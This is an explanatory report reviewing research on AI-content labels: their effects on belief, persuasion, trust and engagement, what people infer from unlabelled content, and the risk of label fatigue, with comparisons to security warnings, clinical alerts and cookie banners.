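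Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated that attaching a note to a post cut later reposts by nearly half, but cut reposts over the post's whole life by only about 12%. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that roughly three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note arrived. Chuai and colleagues (2024) compared engagement with misleading posts before and after X introduced Community Notes. They found no significant reduction and also attributed this to the delay. The two findings are compatible, since Chuai and colleagues included many posts that never received a note.

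In an experiment, Ofcom showed 6,000 UK adults a simulated feed of ten true posts and five false ones. Labels attributed to fact-checkers or to AI helped people identify the false posts, but crowdsourced notes on their own had no statistically significant effect. Part of the difference may come from the wording, because the fact-checker label said the information was fake, while the note said it "might be".

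Provenance checks could shorten the delay. Finding out whether the river wall broke may take the editor an hour of phone calls, but reading a watermark takes seconds, and a volunteer could put the result straight into a note. Collecting ratings for the note would still take time, and the note wouldn't reach people who had received the clip in a private message.

A platform can remove the wait by automatically checking each upload. Google now sells companies access to an AI detector for purposes such as sorting feeds, preventing insurance fraud and labelling synthetic media. If the generator marked the flood clip and the mark survived, a single check could label the clip for everyone who later sees it on that platform, without any of them having to check it.

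## What do labels change in the people who see them?

Suppose the platform runs that check and puts "AI-generated" on the flood clip, and the man on the bus notices. He has learned something about how the clip was made. He may also stop believing that the wall broke, think worse of the account that posted the clip, change his view of the town's flood defences or decide against sharing it. Researchers have measured these effects separately, and a label often changes one but barely affects another.

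### Recognising that AI was used

In experiments, most people believe what a label tells them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a short argument for a public policy. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote every argument, but the researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing. Of those told that the author was an AI, 94.6% believed it. Of those told nothing, 31% thought an AI had written the argument, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure.

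The 94.6% is probably close to a ceiling, because participants had one message in front of them and no reason to hurry. Labels on pictures are harder to notice. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post with a misleading AI-made image, and most also saw a small banner beneath it. Some later said they had missed the banner at first glance. The flood example assumed that half of viewers notice and understand a label, and neither experiment can show whether half is right for someone scrolling on a bus.

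A label matters more when the picture gives no clue about whether it is AI-made. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat et al., 2026) recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people looking at real and AI-made faces. The measured signals did not differ between real and AI-made faces, but they did differ between labelled and unlabelled faces within roughly a third of a second, whether or not the label was correct. The paper infers that viewers have little basis for rejecting a wrong label. That goes a little far, since earlier raters had agreed that the AI faces in the study looked artificial, and a person may notice things that these brain signals do not register.

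### Believing the claim

Wittenberg and colleagues found that every label they tried lowered belief in the post's claim. In their first experiment, the plain "AI-Generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, which would move a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile. All the images were misleading, so any loss of belief was an improvement.

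Labels also lower belief in ordinary news articles. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, a line at the end attributed the article to ChatGPT. The sample was drawn from randomly chosen postal addresses, so it represents the British public better than the volunteer online panels used in most such experiments. The label cut the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. It had no measurable effect on support for the policy or on general worry about misinformation.

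Some of that loss may come from unfamiliarity with AI. Before showing the article, the researchers gave half of the participants a short, neutral explanation of generative AI. Their estimates imply that the label caused a loss of about 0.24 points among people who had not read the explanation and about 0.08 among those who had. The fieldwork took place in mid-2024, and the British public has had more contact with AI since then.

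### When viewers read origin as a verdict

An AI label indicates where content came from. Testing whether viewers also treat it as a judgment on truth requires labelling true claims as well as false ones. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) did this in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, in which 1,354 people in the US and the EU each judged 24 posts. Half the posts had AI-made images and half had human-made ones, and each half contained six true claims and six false ones. The claims paired with AI images included a false one that a migrant mob had stormed a hospital in Birmingham and a true one that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of *Wednesday*.

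Labels slightly helped people reject false claims with AI images, raising the chance of a correct judgement from 82.1% to 84.9%. They also made people less willing to believe true claims with AI images, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made photographs. Overall, participants who saw labels were marginally worse at telling true claims from false ones. For a person with no leaning towards either answer, this would mean judging about 58% of claims correctly instead of 59%. People kept relying on the labels even when the researchers put a third of them on the wrong images.

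The instructions may have encouraged this. Participants knew that they had to spot false claims and that the platform labelled suspected AI images, so it was reasonable for them to treat the label as a clue. The team also had to write the true captions for AI images itself, because it found too few suitable posts on fact-checking sites.

Viewers are sometimes right to treat a label as evidence about whether a claim is true. The man on the bus believes the wall broke only because he has apparently watched it break, so he should be less sure once he learns that nobody filmed it. The evidence for Lady Gaga's casting never depended on the picture, so a label on the picture should make no difference. Viewers go wrong when a label makes them doubt a claim that doesn't depend on the labelled picture. Wittenberg and colleagues cite an experiment on news headlines that points to one cause, which is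 that people who saw an AI label assumed AI had fabricated the whole story.

Whether labels make people more accurate therefore depends on how much of the labelled content is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a label stops 3 in every 100 viewers from believing a post, whether or not it is true. If 100 people each see 100 labelled posts, of which 20 are false, the labels prevent 60 mistaken beliefs and cause 240 mistaken doubts. The two numbers would be equal only if half the posts were false. A rule confined to realistic depictions of events, like the EU's on deepfakes, should be better for accuracy than one that labels every AI-made illustration.

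### Persuasion

People can know that AI made something and still be persuaded by it. In a study by Gallegos and colleagues, policy arguments raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Labelling the arguments as AI-generated changed that by 0.11 points compared with no label. The margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about 1.7 points, so the label removed less than a fifth of the arguments' effect. The label also did not change ratings of accuracy or willingness to share. But for older participants, arguments labelled as AI-written were about 3 points less persuasive than arguments labelled as human-written.

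Calling the author an "expert" AI model may have given the arguments some authority that a plain "AI-generated" label would not. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which few people have firm views and wrote the arguments in a factual style, which they think readers find credible whoever the author is. But Wang and colleagues, using a different label, country and topic, also found no change in support for the policy.

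Deepfake videos can influence people even after an explicit warning. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, by Clark and Lewandowsky, reports three experiments in which people watched deepfakes of someone appearing to confess to a crime or a moral lapse. One video, described in the supplementary material, shows a fictional local politician talking quietly in a bar for a minute, apparently to someone off camera. Many participants who knew from a warning that the video was fake still relied on it when they judged the person's guilt. The samples were 175, 275 and 223 people, according to a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI.

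Participants knew almost nothing else about the politician, so the questions about his guilt may have led them to rely on the only material they had. A real candidate has a record and supporters. Even so, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which political deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they targeted, and fact-checks repaired only part of the damage.

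These results are compatible with those of Wittenberg and colleagues, who found that people believed labelled posts less than unlabelled ones. Clark and Lewandowsky found that a fake still affects people who know it is fake. A label on a deepfake of a politician is therefore worth having, but it is a poor substitute for taking the video down, especially for the person in the video.

### Trust in people who disclose

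A label can also change what viewers think of whoever used the AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments with more than 5,000 participants, which found that people trust someone less after learning that the person used AI for a task. The effect held for supervisors, professors, analysts, artists and investment funds. Schilke and Reimann's explanation is that people see work done with AI as less legitimate. Datbot, another vendor's blog, puts the loss of trust at 18% among investors judging a company by its advertisement and 20% among clients of graphic designers.

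Changing the wording of the disclosure did not prevent the loss, and neither did making it compulsory. This matters for legislators, who might hope that a universal duty would remove the stigma because people would not read anything into a disclosure that everyone has to make.

The University of Arizona, where both researchers work, reports that trust falls further when somebody else exposes the AI use than when the person discloses it. Suppose a designer loses 20% of a client's trust by disclosing AI use and 30% by being exposed. A designer who cares only about trust does better by hiding it unless the chance of exposure is above two in three. Since two-thirds of the deepfakes in the Maastricht and St. Gallen audit carried no AI label, creators on large platforms can reasonably expect to escape notice. Better detection would change this calculation more than a better-worded label.

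The size of the penalty probably depends on what the audience expected. People who pay a designer or submit an essay to a professor expect that person to do the work themselves, but the man on the bus may not have looked at which account posted the flood clip.

### Likes, shares and clicks

People share things that amuse or alarm them without being sure they are true, so a label can lower belief without reducing sharing. In both of Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, the "AI-Generated" label lowered belief but had no clear effect on how likely people said they were to share, like or comment. In the first experiment, the three labels that did not mention AI, such as "Manipulated" and "False", did reduce sharing and liking.

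On TikTok, AI disclosure seems to slightly reduce the likes a post receives. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024), in *Made with AI*, compared engagement with posts before and after the platform began to require disclosure. According to the newsletter Science Says, the study covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, and disclosed posts received 7 to 8% fewer likes. An important advantage over surveys is that the study measured real behaviour. But creators decide which posts to disclose, and those posts may differ from the rest in ways that a comparison over time cannot fully account for.

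Carney and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. A later abstract, *Made with AI* (2025), reports that viewers took the disclosure as a sign that the creator had made less effort, and felt less of the one-sided bond that followers form with creators. It rules out lower perceived quality and fear of manipulation as explanations for the penalty, which shrank when the disclosure made clear that the creator had worked hard.

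This could explain why Wittenberg and colleagues found so little effect. The posts they tested were misinformation from accounts that participants did not follow, so participants had no attachment to them that a label could weaken. If that is right, a label reduces likes for an honest travel blogger with loyal followers but does almost nothing to slow the spread of a stranger's post about a fake flood.

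Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026) found much larger penalties in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*. In two online experiments, 325 and 371 people viewed Instagram profiles with pictures labelled human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. The table shows how many percentage points lower emotional engagement was for posts with the AI labels than for those labelled human-created. The figures come from Sørensen's report for the researchers' university, *AI labels reduce social media engagement*.

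| Kind of post | AI-enhanced | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| **Emotional, such as a travel influencer's sunset** | 24 | 46 |
| **Informational, such as a product feature** | 13 | 27 |

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of a labelling law. Ordinary posts carry no "human-created" label, and such a label may raise engagement. The outcome in the table is also a self-reported feeling, which can drop a lot without stopping someone from liking a post.

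The only large randomised test on a live audience concerns advertising. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a field experiment with over 1.8 million consumers, some of whom learned that the influencer they saw was AI-made. Disclosure reduced link clicks and three-second video plays, particularly for the most lifelike influencers. This supports the direction of Carney and colleagues' result, though clicking on an influencer's link is a different decision from believing news.

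The findings do not all agree. Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes a study of short videos in which disclosing AI use raised engagement but lowered viewers' opinion of their quality. Curiosity could explain this pattern, as could comments complaining about the AI, which count as engagement.

No comparable field experiment seems to have measured how labels affect belief, and survey experiments are weak evidence of it. Nearly all of them show a post to people who have agreed to pay attention and then ask about it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues displayed the questions beside each post. A label's average effect shrinks as fewer people notice it, so if half as many notice it in a real feed, a 0.14 drop in belief becomes about 0.07. Most participants also saw the label for the first time and only once, which leaves open how people respond after seeing many labels.

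### Wording, placement and detail

The first work on label wording asked how people understand each term. In a 2023 study by Epstein and colleagues, which Höltervennhoff and colleagues summarise, people correctly matched "AI Generated" and "AI Manipulated" to content made with AI, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to imply an intention to mislead. A platform that wants to disclose the use of AI without accusing anybody of deception should therefore avoid the last two terms.

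Wittenberg and colleagues tested how a label's wording affects belief. The label "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations, about twice as much as "AI-Generated". In their second experiment, a label stating both that AI had generated the image and that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. This was less than the sum of the two statements' separate effects, but the combined label was still among the strongest.

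A platform cannot tell from a watermark whether an image misleads, so if it put the combined label on everything with a watermark, it would also accuse the museum with the Roman harbour of misleading people.

Gamage and colleagues (2025) compared ten label designs that varied in sentiment, colour and icon, position, and level of detail. Every design led people to think that AI had made or edited the content. The design affected how much they trusted the label, but none of the labels changed engagement. More detail does not seem to reduce engagement on social media. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 participants found more detailed labels more transparent and engaged with the images as much as before. In Prajod and colleagues' study, however, news readers trusted articles less after a detailed disclosure, perhaps because a paragraph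 about AI's tasks raises doubts about the journalist that a short label on an image does not.

In a laboratory study by Mitrevska and colleagues, people looked at labelled faces in more and shorter glances without spending longer on them overall, so a label close to the subject takes some attention away from it. The label's timing also matters to creators. Seeger and colleagues found that showing the label after the post recovered about 13 percentage points of emotional engagement for AI-enhanced pictures, but none for fully generated ones. EU law does not allow this delay for deepfakes, because the label must reach people no later than their first exposure.

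Wessel, one of the three Copenhagen researchers, told Sørensen that many platforms deliberately make labels easy to overlook. He said Meta's own figures show that only about 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels. At that rate, an explanation shown only after a tap would reach very few people, though users can read a label without tapping it.

### Why people still want labels

Surveys show strong demand for labels. According to the public relations agency Sherlock Communications, 76% of US adults told Pew in 2025 that it was extremely or very important to be able to tell AI-made content from human work, and 12% were confident they could. In an Ipsos poll across 30 countries, 79% agreed that companies should have to disclose their use of AI. This support is too broad to dismiss, although respondents give up nothing by agreeing and the Ipsos question covers far more than pictures in a feed.

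Supporters of labelling can reply to the weak results on persuasion and sharing that labels were never meant to change either. People may want to know that a portrait is synthetic because they want to support human artists or because they are comparing their own bodies with it, and for them a label succeeds when it tells them the origin. Wittenberg and colleagues make a similar point about engagement: if a label is only meant to inform, it is working as intended even when it doesn't change sharing. On this view, it is a side effect that labels make people believe true claims less, and better wording and teaching people what AI labels mean should be used to reduce it.

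However, the demand for labels rests partly on the misreading. Höltervennhoff and colleagues held five focus groups with 18 people before their experiment, and many of them liked the idea of labels. One said, "So you don't have to question yourself whether something is real or not". Half said they would think worse of content with an AI label. When the researchers explained that labels can be missing or wrong, many participants said that seeing such errors would make them lose confidence in the system, though most still wanted it.

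## What do people conclude about content that has no label?

Labels can save people from questioning what they see, as the focus-group participant hoped, only if posts without a label are genuine. The man on the bus scrolls past far more posts without a label than with one. If he takes a missing label as a sign of authenticity, labelling some AI content will make AI content without a label more convincing to him.

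### Fact-check warnings and the implied truth effect

Researchers first measured this effect with warnings on false news. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) argue that because fact-checkers cannot examine everything, a headline without a warning may be unchecked, or it may have been checked and found true. A reader who thinks the second is possible has a reason to believe the headline a little more. In their mathematical model, this holds whatever the reader believed beforehand, and however often the reader thinks fact-checkers check headlines or make mistakes.

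In one experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. Some participants saw six of the 12 false headlines with the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook introduced after the 2016 election. The tag lowered a headline's perceived accuracy by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. Participants who saw tags rated the untagged headlines, both true and false, 0.011 higher than people who saw no tags did. The researchers asked some of the participants who had seen tags about the untagged headlines, and 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified them.

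In the second experiment, researchers asked 1,568 social media users which headlines they would consider sharing. The warning was much more obvious, with the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The researchers told everyone that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines. One group saw no stamps, a second saw "FALSE" on three-quarters of the false headlines, and a third saw those stamps plus "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines. The table shows the share of headlines that people would consider sharing.

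| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False, stamped** | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| **False, not stamped** | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| **True, not stamped** | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| **True, stamped** | – | – | 46.0% |

Warnings therefore reduce overall belief in false headlines only if fact-checkers review enough of them. The break-even point is about a quarter of false headlines by the first experiment's estimates and about a third by the second's.

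David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the effect "is actually perfectly rational". That was true in the second experiment, where 12 of the 16 false headlines carried a stamp and none of the 16 true ones did, so 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true. Readers were right to trust the unstamped headlines more, but this also increased their trust in the four false ones.

### Tests with AI labels

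First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* asked whether labels on manipulated media would have an "implied un-manipulated effect". *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* distinguishes two ways a missing AI label could mislead viewers. They may conclude that the picture is authentic or that the claim made with it is true.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested whether labels make unlabelled pictures seem more authentic. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with AI-made or AI-altered pictures and six with real news photographs, and asked whether each event had taken place. Two groups saw a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading", on three of the six AI pictures. Both labels lowered belief in the labelled pictures by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Belief in unlabelled pictures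 rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much.

Most of that gain may have gone to the real photographs. They gained 0.024, while unlabelled AI pictures gained 0.011, which was too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment had too few participants to establish that the two gains differed. If the gain is mainly in real photographs of real events, it is a benefit, because people became slightly more willing to believe something true. The participants had an average age of 31 and were confident with the internet, so the result may not hold for older viewers.

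Trusting a genuine photograph does harm when its caption is false. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people more readily believed false posts with human-made pictures, such as one claiming that somebody had seen an unknown species at Chernobyl, when other posts in the feed had AI labels. The coefficients of their statistical model imply that these labels cut the chance of correctly rejecting such a claim by about three percentage points. Labels raised the chance of rejecting false claims with AI pictures by roughly the same amount, so the benefit and the harm nearly cancelled out.

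Unlike the readers of Snopes stamps, these participants had no good reason for their inference. False claims were equally common with both kinds of picture, so a missing label was no evidence of whether a claim was true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that viewers may have expected the platform to label every falsehood. Or the labels may have drawn attention to AI and away from older forms of deception, such as presenting footage of a 2021 flood as new.

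Other results count against a general rise in trust in unlabelled content. Labels did not make people more likely to believe true claims with human-made photographs, as such a rise would have. In an earlier study of news headlines by Altay and Gilardi, AI labels had no measurable effect on unlabelled items. And 67.3% of the participants who saw only correct labels said they had noticed AI pictures without one, although there were none. The question may have suggested this to them, but many of them evidently did not regard a missing label as proof of a human photographer.

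### What a missing label should tell a rational viewer

How much a missing label should reassure a viewer depends mainly on coverage. Let *p* be the share of items that AI made, *c* the share of those that carry a label, and *f* the share of genuine items that carry one by mistake. The probability that an item without a label is AI-made is

p(1 − c) ÷ [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose that AI made 30% of items and that platforms wrongly label 1% of genuine ones. Both numbers are assumptions. At 33% coverage, the rate that the Maastricht and St. Gallen audit found for deepfakes, the formula gives

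(0.3 × 0.67) ÷ (0.3 × 0.67 + 0.7 × 0.99) ≈ 0.22.

The table adds two coverage rates, 61% from the same audit's test uploads and a hypothetical 95%. The last column shows the probability that a labelled item is AI-made.

| Coverage | No label: chance that AI made it | Label: chance that AI made it |
|---|---|---|
| **33%** | 22% | 93% |
| **61%** | 14% | 96% |
| **95%** | 2% | 98% |

Unlike a label, which is strong evidence at any of these coverage rates, a missing label is strong evidence only when nearly all AI content is labelled. At 33% coverage, the man on the bus should lower his estimate of the chance that an unlabelled clip is AI-generated from 30% to 22%. If he believes that the platform labels 95% of AI clips, he will lower it to 2%, about a tenth of the correct figure. This mistake is plausible, since Höltervennhoff and colleagues concluded from their focus groups that people may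 overestimate how widely platforms use AI detectors.

In experiments so far, people have, if anything, reacted too little to a missing label. In the German study, three of the nine unlabelled pictures were AI-made, so a participant who knew the mix would have cut the probability of AI origin from 50% to 33%. Ratings moved by about two points on the equivalent scale. The comparison is rough because participants did not know the mix and could judge the pictures by eye. On those estimates, labels would lower average belief in AI pictures if they covered more than about one in six of them, and both audit rates are well above that.

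These averages are a poor guide to deliberate fakes from generators that leave no mark, for which coverage is close to zero. But viewers may have learned from hundreds of honestly labelled clips to expect a notice on AI content. That expectation would do the most to make the unlabelled flood clip seem real on a platform that labels ordinary AI content well.

### Does checking avoid the problem?

On-demand verification has the same weakness. If AI makes 30% of pictures, a "nothing found" result from the single-company tool in the earlier example would lower the probability that a picture is AI-generated only to 27%. A missing label would lower it more at 33% coverage.

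A "nothing found" result may still seem more reassuring than a missing label. Someone who sees an unlabelled picture may never think about the missing label, whereas someone who uploads a picture has asked whether AI made it and will read the reply as an answer. Nobody seems to have tested how people interpret "nothing found" compared with a missing label. However, Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that participants in the earlier provenance study by Feng and colleagues confused the picture's credibility with that of the provenance indicator.

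Checking has two advantages. Only people who check can misread the result, and the tool can show its limits beside the answer. But if a duty editor misreads a result, she may present a fake as genuine to her whole audience.

### Suspicion in a mixed feed

People who know that AI content is circulating may also become suspicious of genuine work. In *AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019), participants imagined they were travellers and rated how much they trusted Airbnb hosts based on their written profiles. Humans had written every profile, but in the first experiment the researchers told one group that an AI system had written all ten and the other that the hosts had. Among the 389 participants left after exclusions, both groups gave an average rating of 66.64 out of 100.

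In two further experiments, participants believed that AI had written some profiles and hosts had written others. They trusted hosts less if a label said that AI had written the profile, or if they suspected it had. Jakesch and colleagues call this the Replicant Effect. Participants tended to suspect the same profiles, probably because they shared an idea of what AI writing looks like. Hosts whose natural style matched that idea lost trust even if they hadn't used AI.

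One explanation is that people penalise AI use only when they can compare it with something else. When every host uses the same system, readers learn nothing about a particular host from an AI-written profile, but when only some hosts use it, readers may infer that this host made less effort. Few participants had encountered such a system in 2019 and they had to imagine it, so the pattern may have changed. It does fit later work on unlabelled content. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), which examines Amazon reviews that accuse books of AI authorship, describes Amazon as a mixed environment in which readers can suspect any book.

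In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026) ran two experiments with 2,000 people on AI retouching, replaced backgrounds and avatars in video calls. They found that AI-mediated video reduced trust between people and made viewers less confident in their own judgements.

Without a label, people also rely on cues that have little to do with origin. According to *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people tend to credit art they like to humans, whether or not a human made it. The experiment could not show whether liking a work makes people think a human made it or the other way round.

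Good labelling could reduce suspicion of honest work. If viewers knew that nearly all AI-generated profiles were labelled, they would have little reason to suspect a host whose unlabelled profile happened to read like AI writing. The assumption that unlabelled content is human-written helps unlabelled fakes, but it would also protect genuine writers. Labelling a larger share of AI content would strengthen that protection and leave fewer unlabelled fakes to benefit.

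### When people dismiss genuine footage as AI-made

If the river wall really did break and a resident filmed it, the council could still claim the video is fake. LeeYouk calls this danger the liar's dividend, because people who want to avoid responsibility can exploit general doubt about whether recordings are real. Dramatic synthetic pictures of disasters may also lead viewers to underestimate real disasters that look less spectacular.

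There is good evidence that people mistake genuine pictures for AI. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults the same news article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI picture. Many people who saw the real photograph believed it was synthetic. People who thought the picture was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, and rated the outlet's quality lower by a similar amount, even when the picture was authentic. The researchers randomly assigned the pictures but not the beliefs, so some people may have suspected the photograph because they already disliked the outlet. Labels slightly reduced these differences but did little to correct mistaken beliefs about where the picture came from.

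Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite two studies in which warnings about deepfakes made viewers more sceptical of genuine videos as well as fake ones. They also cite an analysis of 67 papers showing that people are more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news, and their own participants leaned the same way. If people usually err towards doubt, a small rise in trust in unlabelled content does less harm than it first appears to.

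A wrong label is worse for the person who took the picture, because it gives others a reason to dismiss the picture. Meta hurriedly changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI Info" after users complained that it had falsely flagged their pictures. One focus group worried that wrongly labelled historical photographs could lead people to question the Holocaust or the 11 September 2001 attacks.

This evidence shows that some people would be inclined to believe politicians or officials who called a real recording fake, but it doesn't measure how often they escape blame this way.

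### Proposed remedies

One proposal is to label genuine content too. In the experiment with Snopes stamps, adding "TRUE" to verified headlines slightly reversed the implied truth effect. The share of participants who thought unstamped headlines had been verified fell from 38.3% to 16.0%. But people also became less willing to share true headlines that had no stamp, as the table of results shows.

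The formula explains both results. A missing label is uninformative when labels reach the same share of AI-made and genuine items, as the stamps did for false and true headlines. If platforms labelled 33% of AI content and showed a camera notice on a third of genuine content, an item with neither would have a 30% chance of being AI-made, the same as before anyone looked for a label. If the notice reached half of genuine content, the chance would rise to 37%, and people whose phones do not sign photographs would face more suspicion.

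YouTube displays "Captured with a camera" on some videos with Content Credentials, but few genuine pictures have a camera record, so for now viewers can infer little from a missing notice. Pawelczyk and colleagues propose a "human-made" label but did not test it. Mitrevska and colleagues labelled some faces "Made by a human" and recommend labelling human work, but they did not measure trust in unlabelled faces. Some participants in LeeYouk's preliminary interviews doubted that anyone could define "human-made" clearly, and expected people to claim it strategically.

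Platforms could also put a notice such as "origin unknown" on unlabelled content. This would make clear that nobody has established where the item came from, but researchers do not seem to have tested it with AI content. If AI made 30% of items and a third of those were labelled, the notice would appear on about nine posts in ten. It may suit checking tools better, because their users have asked about a particular file, and "origin unknown" is harder to misread as "genuine" than "no AI detected".

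Explaining the labelling rule takes less work, but the evidence that it works is discouraging. Participants in the Snopes experiment had read that unchecked headlines would carry no stamp, yet 38.3% thought the unstamped ones had been verified. This is weaker evidence against explanation than it looks, because many of these participants were partly right. Under the stated rule, most of the unstamped headlines had been checked. Höltervennhoff and colleagues did not warn their participants against inferring anything from a missing label, and they recommend testing whether teaching people about such side effects would help.

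An explanation would be most useful if it included a number. A viewer who reads that a platform labels about a third of its realistic AI videos can work out that a missing label means little. The warning "some AI content may not be labelled" would be true whether the platform labelled 33% of those videos or 95%. Platforms would first have to measure their coverage and publish it.

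## Do people stop noticing labels as labels multiply?

Labelling more AI content would make a missing label more informative, but people would also see more labels. Irfan (2026), in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, predicts that most people will then stop noticing them, much as they learned to skip banner advertisements. This is usually called label fatigue, a term that covers three processes.

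Habituation is the fall in attention when someone sees the same signal repeatedly. Dilution occurs when labels cover so much content that they give viewers little help in judging which posts deserve caution. Labels lose credibility when viewers notice wrong ones and start to ignore the right ones too. A new icon might help with habituation, but it would do little for viewers who have seen labels on many harmless videos or wrongly applied to their own photographs.

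### Security warnings

The best evidence on habituation comes from studies of computer security warnings. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at such warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply after the second exposure.

An overlapping team, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, then followed people for longer in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. In one experiment, they put 15 young adults in a scanner at the same time each day for five days. Participants saw each of 40 warnings four times a day and rated its severity. The number of times their eyes settled on a warning fell from an average of 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the last. Some attention returned overnight, but not enough to stop the decline. Still, participants looked at the warnings about four-fifths as much on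 the last day as on the first, though by the end they had seen each one 20 times.

The team's field experiment measured behaviour over three weeks, as 102 students downloaded and ranked apps from a store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a notice listed the permissions the app requested on the student's own phone. The instructions told students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as permission to sell their browsing data. Students who saw a notice that always looked the same rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. Among students who saw a notice whose colours, symbols or animation kept changing, the rate fell from 87% to 76%.

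Students saw about 4.7 notices per weekday, or roughly 71 in all. Someone who scrolls past 100 posts a day in a feed where 40% carry labels would see 71 labels in under two days.

However, the app store notice interrupted students and required a decision, while a label in a feed does neither. A label therefore gets less attention from the start, and nobody knows whether it also loses attention faster. Impatience may explain some of the fall, because students who rejected an app had to choose another. Students may also have learned that the risky apps were harmless, since the researchers had checked that all of them were safe. But neither explanation accounts for the 21-point gap between the groups, which is the clearest sign of habituation.

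Habituation may also make people miss a change in a label's wording. Vance and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession. When its text changed, only 14% noticed immediately. If a platform used the same small banner for both "AI-generated" and "AI-generated and misleading", few viewers might notice the more serious version.

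People may stop noticing a label even before it becomes common. According to *The Fog of Warnings*, which reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study, people who tune out everyday notifications can carry the habit over to security warnings, and this may happen even if they can consciously tell the two apart. The effect was weaker for warnings that looked different or required a different action. It would probably be stronger for an AI notice in the same small grey type as the music credit and the "paid partnership" line.

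### Alerts in medical software

Doctors and nurses override between 49% and 96% of the alerts they see in software for prescribing drugs and keeping patient records, according to earlier research that Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) cite in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Their own study covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts in three and a half years. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

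Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for why clinicians dismiss alerts. If clinicians grow used to an alert, they should accept it less often over time. If they are overloaded, those who receive more alerts should accept a smaller share. The data supported overload. With each additional reminder per visit, the likelihood of accepting any reminder fell by 30%, so a clinician who accepted 20% at three reminders per visit would accept about 14% at four. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

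This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial, because clinicians who receive many reminders may differ in other ways from those who receive few. Six reminders are also a small sample. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which responses to trial-recruitment alerts fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. A 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, still treats alert fatigue as the central challenge for such software. It describes a British study in which nurses with more than 20 alerts per shift reported losing more vigilance than those with fewer than 10.

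Clinicians must dismiss an alert and have a professional duty to consider it, so their override rates cannot be used to predict how many people would ignore a label. The comparison is more useful for considering the effect of volume. If overload matters more than familiarity, the number of labels in a feed matters more than how long people have known the icon.

### Cookie banners

Irfan's main analogy is with cookie consent notices on websites. The EU's data protection law took effect in May 2018, and more than 60% of popular European websites soon showed these notices. Utz and Degeling (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, wrote that users had quickly grown tired of them. But their experiments, with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website, tested the notices' position, choices and wording and did not measure fatigue.

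Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, tested fatigue directly. American volunteers installed a browser extension that showed its own cookie banners during a week of ordinary browsing. Of the 563 people in the main analysis, half saw a banner at most once every 10 minutes and half at most once an hour. The first group saw banners on 53% of the sites they visited and the second on 30%, but the two groups made similar choices. Any fatigue from more frequent banners over the week was too small for this experiment to detect.

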